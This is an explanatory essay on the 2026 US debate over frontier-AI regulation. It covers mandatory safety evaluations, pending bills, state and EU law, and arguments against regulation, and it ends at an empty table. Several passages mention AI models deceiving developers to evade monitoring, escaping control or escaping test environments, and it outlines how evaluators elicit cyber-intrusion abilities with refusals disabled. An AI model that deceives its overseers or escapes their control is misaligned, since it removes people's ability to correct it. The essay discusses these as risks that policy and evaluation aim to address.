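# Opposing all regulation of AI, and the case for and against mandatory safety evaluations

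## The kinds of AI rules in dispute and the proposals of 2026

AI regulation means the laws and enforceable duties that governments place on the people who build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some people oppose any new AI regulation because they think regulation tends to do harm and to favour established firms. Others, including many who are usually hostile to regulation, would accept a few narrow duties, above all a duty to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release.

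The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those built by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, drafters use measurable thresholds, usually based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the United States, the threshold is usually 10²⁶ operations. Many drafts also set a minimum revenue or spending, so that the heavier duties apply to only a few companies.

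### Old law, lawsuits, promises and prior requirements

Many existing laws apply to AI without mentioning it. Fraud is illegal even if a chatbot writes the letter, and a bank can't reject applicants because of their race, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. One section of President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on such laws. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes it lists, on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, are decades old, and the section adds no rule for developers.

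Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. An injured person sues, and a court decides whether the maker was careless or the product defective. Developers don't need permission beforehand, but the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful. Some legislators are trying to widen liability by statute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) over hacking by those agents.

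A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without a statute requiring it. A company that voluntarily lets outsiders test its models, for example, may later stop. Breaking a public promise can still damage the company's reputation or, if the promise misled customers, expose it to liability under consumer-protection law.

A prior requirement, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, binds before anything has gone wrong. A developer that skips a required test has broken the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. This is the kind of rule that the dispute is really about, and prior requirements differ enormously in how much they demand. From lightest to heaviest:

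1. The developer must publish a safety plan, a document setting out which dangers it looks for and what it will do on finding them.
2. The developer must test its own models and report the results, to the public or to an agency.
3. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or audits safety practices, must check the developer's work.
4. Government staff must test the model themselves.
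5. The developer needs the government's consent before release. This is approval regulation, the American system for new drugs: mandatory tests, plus an official who can refuse.
6. Nobody may build or release the technology at all.

Real measures often combine several of these, and measures with the same label can differ. An auditor may check whether a developer followed its own plan or judge whether the plan was adequate, and a developer with a weak plan can pass the first test but fail the second. Government testing also need not include power over release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test frontier models by agreement with their developers, and neither can block a release.

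Some powers to stop a model fall short of approval regulation. Approval regulation requires an official's permission before a developer can deploy a model, whereas an emergency power lets the developer proceed until an official objects and gives reasons. Some proposals fall between mandatory testing and full approval. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the developer's duties under a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

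### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Evaluators begin by choosing a threat, a specific way the model could lead to harm, because they cannot test for danger in general. For example, they might worry that a criminal with little skill could use a new model to take over a company's computer network.

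The evaluators then set tasks that simulate the threat. Here they might build a copy of a small corporate network, isolated from the internet, with weaknesses found in real networks, such as an unpatched server or a password that an administrator used twice. The model starts with an ordinary employee's account and has to reach the machine that controls all the others. The evaluators divide the task into stages so they can see how far a model got if it failed.

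The next stage is elicitation, in which evaluators try to get the model's best performance. A model may fail in a plain chat window at something it can do with better tools. So the evaluators connect it to a command line, give it time, try different instructions, and often use a version whose refusals the developer has switched off, since a determined attacker may find a way around them. They also repeat the test. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An attacker who tries fifty times will succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

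The evaluators compare the result with a threshold, preferably one fixed in advance. In this case, the threshold might be completing the whole intrusion without human help. A sensible threshold marks the point at which the model would change what real attackers can do, so evaluators like to have a human baseline, such as how far a novice gets with only a search engine.

Then somebody decides. The developer, or whoever holds the power, can release the model, add safeguards, limit it to vetted users such as network defenders, or hold it back. If the developer adds safeguards, the evaluators may test those too, by trying to get round them. (How far anyone should trust the results is a dispute in its own right.)

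### The federal order and the September accord

So far the federal government has relied on developers' consent. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, which comes before public release. The benchmark covers only cyber ability and has no counterpart for biology. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

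On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. No government body picks the auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no single testing method. The signatories agreed that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

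### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte's office announced its introduction on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction and referral to two House committees on the same day, although Crowell & Moring dates the bill to June.

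The June date probably belongs to the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft from the same two members. The FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for one part of that draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The June draft had the director of CAISI license the outside verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

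The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers of frontier developer, each of which adds to the duties of the one below. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

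Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model before or at its release, and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents cover theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Large developers would also have to write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed it.

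Very large developers would also be judged on whether their safeguards are adequate. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation with a federal licence, give it unredacted records and access to staff, and accept a report from it at least every six months. Safeguards would have to be good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if it results from the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

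The bill does not require developers to wait for a verifier before releasing a model. But a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the limits on these orders. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for most other breaches.

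The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but the US House of Representatives text gives her no power to lower them. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill would also preempt (override) state law by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. General laws, protections for minors and state rules on how people use AI would survive.

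### Other federal proposals

On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which is much closer to approval regulation. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, whereas a drug company must wait for approval even when the regulator is late.

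Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models for serious risks and publish the results in some form, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the developers and their models. The bill would give the department less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and could do so only if there were a near-term risk of harm, on roughly the FRONTIER Act's scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

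Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework without legislative text on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested dividing the work by threat. Testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need people with national-security expertise, while outside organisations could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. The framework does not specify how the standards would be enforced.

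The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The firm also lists a "kill switch" bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would require developers to keep the technical means to turn their systems off, and a proposal from Senator Mark Warner for a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

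### State and European law

The states acted first. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. All covered developers must issue a report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related statute, and the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets all three.

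State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. In its original form, the bill would let state-designated private bodies certify AI models. Certification would be optional, but a developer with a certificate would have a better defence if sued over harm. The bill is partly a liability proposal and partly an independent audit proposal.

In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models do not need approval before release, but since August 2025 they have had to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission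 can call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Measure and status | Who is covered | Who tests or checks | How long it takes | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June, White House; in force | Models that the NSA director designates for cyber ability | Federal government, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Nobody, under the order |
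| White House accord, September; voluntary | Six signatory companies | Internal team and external auditor | No set period | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, US House of Representatives; in committee | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Developer; yearly auditor for large firms; licensed verifier for very large ones | Verifier reports at least every six months; no wait before release | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
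| American AI Security Act, per MeriTalk; in committee | Covered foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | NSA | 30 days, extendable by 30 | Government, through NSA recommendations, unless it misses the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft, per Baker Botts; private draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Developer and registered evaluators | Regular reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
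| Cantwell framework, per Roll Call; no bill text | Frontier models under NIST standards | Government and outside testers | Continuous | Not settled |
| Sanders-Casar ban, per Crowell & Moring; introduced | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | No testing route to release of superintelligence | Pause until a new agency exists | The statute itself |
| California SB 53; in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Report due by release | Nobody |
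| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Developer | Incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody |
| California SB 813; introduced 2025 | Developers who seek a certificate | Private certifying bodies | No wait before release | Nobody |
| EU AI Act; enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider; AI Office or its experts | No wait before release | European Commission, after release |

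### Congress after the November elections

None of the federal bills has become law, and those in committee will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate with new Democratic majorities. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put those majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report cited in the roundup, her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

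John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have held separate negotiations in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a September Reuters report on the measures they were considering. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block unsafe models, and the bill would preempt state law. Companies could contest a block in federal court. The senators had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts, while Roll Call quotes Cruz as saying he would like to see "independent judges".

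As of 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. President Trump remains hostile to anything that might slow the industry. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and overriding a veto would take eleven more senators and about thirty more House members than they have.

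## The case against any new regulation of AI

Most of the arguments against regulating AI are older than today's models, and the best-known evidence for them comes from drug regulation. Opponents took them up again in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering holding back advanced models until developers had proven them safe, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs. The White House soon played down the remark, but Neil Chilson answered it at length in his technology-policy newsletter, in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Opponents writing in 2026 therefore often attacked requiring approval before release, and it isn't always clear how much of their argument applies to milder rules.

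### Nobody knows enough yet to write good rules

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, developed the idea of permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be able to use new technology without prior approval and that harms should be dealt with as they appear. The argument is that a general-purpose technology has more uses than anyone can list, and people mostly learn which ones are harmful by watching what happens. Rules written before then can only target the harms their drafters imagined, so they may burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. They are also hard to change once companies have organised themselves around them.

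An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, applied the idea to AI when driverless cars were the main worry. It advised regulators to rely on existing law, wait for insurers and competitors to respond, and save new legal measures for "truly hard problems".

Thierer (2025) cited the history of the internet in testimony to a House subcommittee. Congress let the internet grow in the 1990s without a licensing agency, and American firms came to lead nearly every part of computing. He called this approach "try-first", and blamed Europe's "regulate-first" approach for its weak digital economy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, disputes this account of Europe. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he attributes Europe's lag mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and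 rigid labour markets. America and Europe differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, applied this argument to large language models in May 2026. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) distinguishes risk, where you can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where you don't know what might go wrong. Trials can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly endless range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their own models can't stop them from making things up. If developers can't predict these failures, Lyons argues, a government certificate of safety would mostly give people false confidence.

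This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general. It is much weaker against testing for one specific ability, such as taking over a company's network, because the evaluator doesn't need to foresee every other use. In Lyons's own example, Anthropic's in-house tests found that its Mythos model could find and exploit security holes across the digital economy, and the company held back its public release. Lyons reasonably takes this as evidence that no mandate was needed. But the tests also found a serious danger before anyone was hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such dangers can't be known in advance.

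### The losses that nobody counts

An official who approves a drug that kills people gets the blame, because the victims can be identified. If the official instead delays a drug that would have saved people, those people die of the disease they already had, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the delay. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too much. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* traces the general point to Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century economist who contrasted the seen effects of a policy with the unseen ones.

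Chilson gives the example of beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay in Communications of the ACM makes a similar calculation for driverless cars, using a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. In the model, a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional road deaths, and a 25% delay leads to 112,400. These figures depend on how safe the cars turn out to be, and the essay assumes they could cut road deaths by as much as 90%.

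#### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic attempt to measure unseen losses. Before 1962, an American drug company already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. The 1962 drug amendments also required companies to prove that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over how companies ran clinical trials.

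Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before, and fitted this equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962:

nₜ = a + bXₜ₋₂ + cPₜ₋₂ − kNₜ₋₁

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures prescriptions sold, P measures spending on doctors, and N is the number of new drugs introduced up to the year before. X and P are averages centred two years earlier, because developing a drug took about two years. The equation predicts more new drugs when the market is growing and fewer when many already exist. It explained about 80% of the yearly variation in new drugs before 1962.

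Peltzman then used his model to predict how many new drugs would be introduced each year after 1962. It predicted about 41 a year, close to the earlier average, but the actual number was about 16. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

Fewer new drugs could still have been a good thing if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman checked this in several ways, including with the American Medical Association's published evaluations. He classed 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 (20%) as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 (just under 10%) from 1964–70. He judged the difference too uncertain to rely on, and the money wasted on such drugs was small compared with the value of the good ones. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law.

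In his final estimate, consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market, plus about $50 million because old drugs faced less price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million a year by not buying ineffective drugs, and he thought that figure should be cut by more than half because demand for bad drugs declined anyway. The net loss was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans then spent on drugs.

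#### What later work changed

Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the entire fall in new drugs, which had several other possible causes. Companies may have already made the easy discoveries. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe deformities in babies, may have frightened doctors and manufacturers whatever the law required. Toxicology was also becoming more thorough and more expensive.

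Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same science and the same scare but much looser regulation. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. They cautiously assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline, and subtracted a matching decline from the American figures. On that assumption, tighter American regulation still multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in cost. Peltzman was probably right that the law seriously damaged innovation, but he overstated how much.

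More recent evidence also favours faster approval. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after Congress renewed a programme for generic drugs in 2017 and barriers to entry fell, more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. Mulligan finds that easier entry discourages innovation somewhat, but that consumers gain more than they lose. He also credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with enormous net benefits.

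Charles Hooper and David Henderson took a harder line in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute (2024). Thalidomide helped get the 1962 amendments passed, but they argue that the amendments wouldn't have kept it off the American market. They blame the law for "six decades of lost lives", in a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. But their account also supports the case for safety review. Thalidomide was still under FDA review when its effects came to light, so the existing safety review kept it off the market, partly because the process was slow.

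#### From drugs to AI

The drug evidence is the best that opponents of regulation have. It shows that requiring approval can do great harm, but it is less clear how much it shows about AI testing. Peltzman's baseline was a system that already required proof of safety before sale, with a deadline for review. He measured the harm from also requiring proof of effectiveness and removing the deadline. His numbers don't show that the older safety review did more harm than good, and companies were introducing about 40 new drugs a year under it.

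Peltzman also left drug safety out of the paper, and warned that his analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. Mandatory AI testing is mainly about unusually harmful models. His measure of benefit, consumer surplus, is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, so it omits harm to those who never bought the product, such as a hospital whose computers a criminal shuts down with a model's help.

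The length of the delay matters too. Chilson contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". But the figure for drugs covers everything from discovery to registration, including research that a company would have to do under any law. The FDA's own review is much shorter. Abiri notes that after Congress introduced user fees and further reforms, the median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, even as approvals rose. Ten months would still be far too long for a model with a useful life of a year. A 30-day test would do much less harm than a delay of ten months, let alone ten years. If every model came out a month late, the public would always be using last month's best models, which is a real drawback, and a bigger one the faster AI improves.

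Nick Gillespie argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026 that delays caused by regulation hurt consumers even when the rules are aimed at large companies. His article, which ran under a headline describing AI regulation as stupid and self-serving, also cited Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that large firms can bear new rules more easily than small ones.

### The law already covers the harms

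Opponents of regulation emphasize that general law already applies to AI. *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (Abbott, 2024) gives the example of a Justice Department investigation, then under way, into landlords suspected of using an algorithm to fix rents. The older essay in Communications of the ACM lists other remedies, including lawsuits over defective products, contract claims, class actions and the Federal Trade Commission's power to police deceptive practices.

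So a new rule would have to cover a harm that existing law misses, or deter harm better than existing law does. Lyons adds that the industry can learn from each lawsuit which abilities and design choices caused a real injury, and build its standards from those results. He admits that this is slower and messier than licensing. Thierer would let states keep punishing harmful uses of AI under their general laws, but not regulate how companies build frontier models.

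If the threat of lawsuits is supposed to make developers careful, they must be liable when other people misuse their models. But the essay in Communications of the ACM also recommends expanding the immunity of intermediaries for what third parties do. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, likewise thinks that someone who makes a general-purpose tool shouldn't normally answer for its misuse. Under this approach, the law would mainly deter the criminal. That may be fine for fraud, but it means relying on the attacker's caution to prevent an attack that causes billions of dollars of damage.

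### Free speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it, and American courts treat it with more suspicion than punishing speech afterwards. Chilson argues that the First Amendment gives AI systems some protection because they are information technologies, and that a drug-style approval process for a tool that generates speech looks a lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

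This argument holds only if a model or its output counts as somebody's protected speech and withholding approval amounts to silencing that person. Chilson states the claim cautiously and cites no court decision on a frontier model, so it is best treated as a serious legal risk for approval regulation, one that would certainly give a developer a reason to sue.

A duty to test is much easier to defend. If a developer must test its model and report what it finds, but may release the model whatever the results, the government hasn't stopped any speech. Most of the FRONTIER Act works this way, though its emergency orders come closer to a restraint. The American AI Security Act is harder to defend, since developers would generally have to wait for government testers before releasing a model. Even then, the government could argue that it was regulating what the model can do to a computer network,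 regardless of the ideas it expresses. Publication duties raise the separate question of whether the government may force a company to speak.

### Rivalry with China

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Opponents of regulation also argue that whichever country leads in AI will gain military and economic power, and that rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. On this view, even a rule that prevented some harm could leave Americans less secure.

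Thierer used the argument mainly against state laws. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country in 2025, including over 130 in New York, and said that the country would hurt itself at the start of the AI race by letting them pile up. A single federal rule wouldn't create that problem.

Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation would serve it. He thinks the China argument works only if the lead gained by going faster lasts, safety rules cause substantial delay, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

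On the first, he reports that Chinese models caught up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These figures are too old to describe today's gap, but they show that a lead can shrink fast. On the second, he points out that China regulates too. Since 2023, its companies have had to pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public. Approval reportedly took about six months for Baidu's ERNIE Bot, although most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks. On the third, he argues that fast, unguarded development helps rivals and criminals get the same dangerous abilities soon afterwards.

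Abiri seriously weakens the idea that America is racing an unregulated opponent. His other evidence is more mixed. America's thin lead means that it gains less from deregulation, but also that a few months of delay could lose the lead altogether. ERNIE Bot's six-month wait is the kind of delay that American opponents of regulation fear. Abiri supports his claim that good rules speed up innovation largely with analogies, such as a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision. Firms that completed their tests there attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act to small banks.

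A pre-release test also affects the race with China less than opponents of regulation suggest. It delays sales to the public, but it needn't delay the training of the next model or stop the armed forces from using the model being tested. Lost revenue could still slow a developer down, but the China argument applies much more strongly to rules that restrict training.

### The argument that regulation makes AI less safe

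Some opponents take the danger of AI seriously and think regulation would increase it. Their argument matters because it doesn't depend on the catastrophic risks being small.

#### Safety staff doing the wrong work

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn wrote a set of short stories called *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In the first, a safety researcher named Alice can't get a new model past the regulator because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos. She is worried about abilities that nobody has explored, but her manager tells her to drop that and satisfy the regulator, or lose her job. Congress passed the rules before a key technical advance. Everyone knows they are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them.

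The mechanism is plausible, although the stories are explicitly exaggerated fiction and aren't evidence that this would happen. Companies have a limited number of good safety researchers, and work with a legal deadline will usually take priority over an open-ended worry. According to the post, there are also nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists, so a legislature has a good chance of picking the wrong one. In another story, the regulator grants computing power to defence contractors and denies it to researchers studying how models work, because the contractors know how to fill in the forms. In a third, the United States bans advanced AI and the research moves to countries that care less about safety.

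The best answer is to choose duties that are hard to misdirect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suggested some in a 2024 debate on the forum LessWrong. Companies would have to disclose what their internal systems can do, and publish a document explaining what goals and limits those systems are supposed to have and why anyone should believe they have them. Because the developer makes its own case, a legislature doesn't have to guess the right checklist years ahead. Writing the document would still take up safety researchers' time, but on a question they should be asking anyway. A detailed statutory list of tests could still go wrong just as Alice's did.

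#### What governments want

Kokotajlo was responding to Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), which starts from the premise that governments respond to incentives like everyone else, and that their incentives are bad for regulating AI. The harm from a global catastrophe would fall mostly outside any one country and after the next election, so politicians will tend to ignore it. They also have strong reasons to build military AI and to protect organised groups. Regulation would therefore slow useful civilian work while leaving the most dangerous projects alone.

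He offers nuclear technology as a precedent. Governments regulated it strictly, and civilian nuclear power stagnated while the same governments built nuclear arsenals. He also expects safety campaigns to lose control of the laws they inspire. The environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews before many federal projects and now hinders clean energy. By his account, the law has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. Even sympathetic lawmakers may misunderstand a warning. In 2023, a senator quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's warning about human extinction back to him, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking about jobs.

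Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation know all this. He said they agree that regulation often misfires but expect things to go even worse without it, so the comparison has to be with what companies will do if left alone. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone should trust firms that care about the next quarter's profit to handle extinction risk. Tabarrok answered that markets do make owners think ahead. For example, a farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, because a ruined farm sells for less. This is true, but only of damage to the farmer's own land. If the farm poisons a river, the damage falls on the neighbours downstream, and the farm's sale price may not change. Catastrophic harm from AI is much more like the poisoned river, and Tabarrok agrees that private development has large external costs.

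His stronger point still holds. Showing that companies have bad incentives isn't enough, because governments could make things worse. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed. He thought very strict regulation could itself lead to catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because officials handled the technical work of controlling AI worse than companies would, and he had seen little writing on the danger. Even Kokotajlo, who supports regulation, admitted that rules built on evaluations and mitigations ran a high risk of regulatory capture.

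#### Power in too few hands

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. Controlling misuse would therefore require keeping the model's weights secret and giving the public only restricted access, through a service such as ChatGPT. But the people with full access could then do things that nobody else could, and would become extremely powerful if AI did. Criminals and foreign governments would steal or copy the weights, while defenders would have only the restricted version. Howard would rather spread the technology widely, so that many more experts can look for threats and prepare defences.

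Others in the LessWrong debate shared this fear but drew the opposite conclusion. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) would itself make totalitarianism more likely, and he supported a pause partly for that reason. Kokotajlo thought some regulation would reduce the danger, because nobody could build such an AI in secret if companies had to report what their internal systems can do. This only partly answers Howard, because outsiders would know what a company has without having access to it.

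Very little of his warning applies to mandatory testing if the developer can release the weights whatever the result. It applies more strongly if the model must pass before release, because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. A pass requirement might therefore ban powerful open models without mentioning them.

Howard also claims that developing a model can't hurt anyone, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This argument holds for a stored file but is weaker for an agent that a company connects to tools and runs internally, because that agent is already in use even though the public has never seen it. His advice to take our time draws on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, so people who expect it much sooner have less reason to wait.

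### What these opponents would accept

Surprisingly few of these writers oppose every possible new rule.

| Writer or publication | Opposes | Accepts or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
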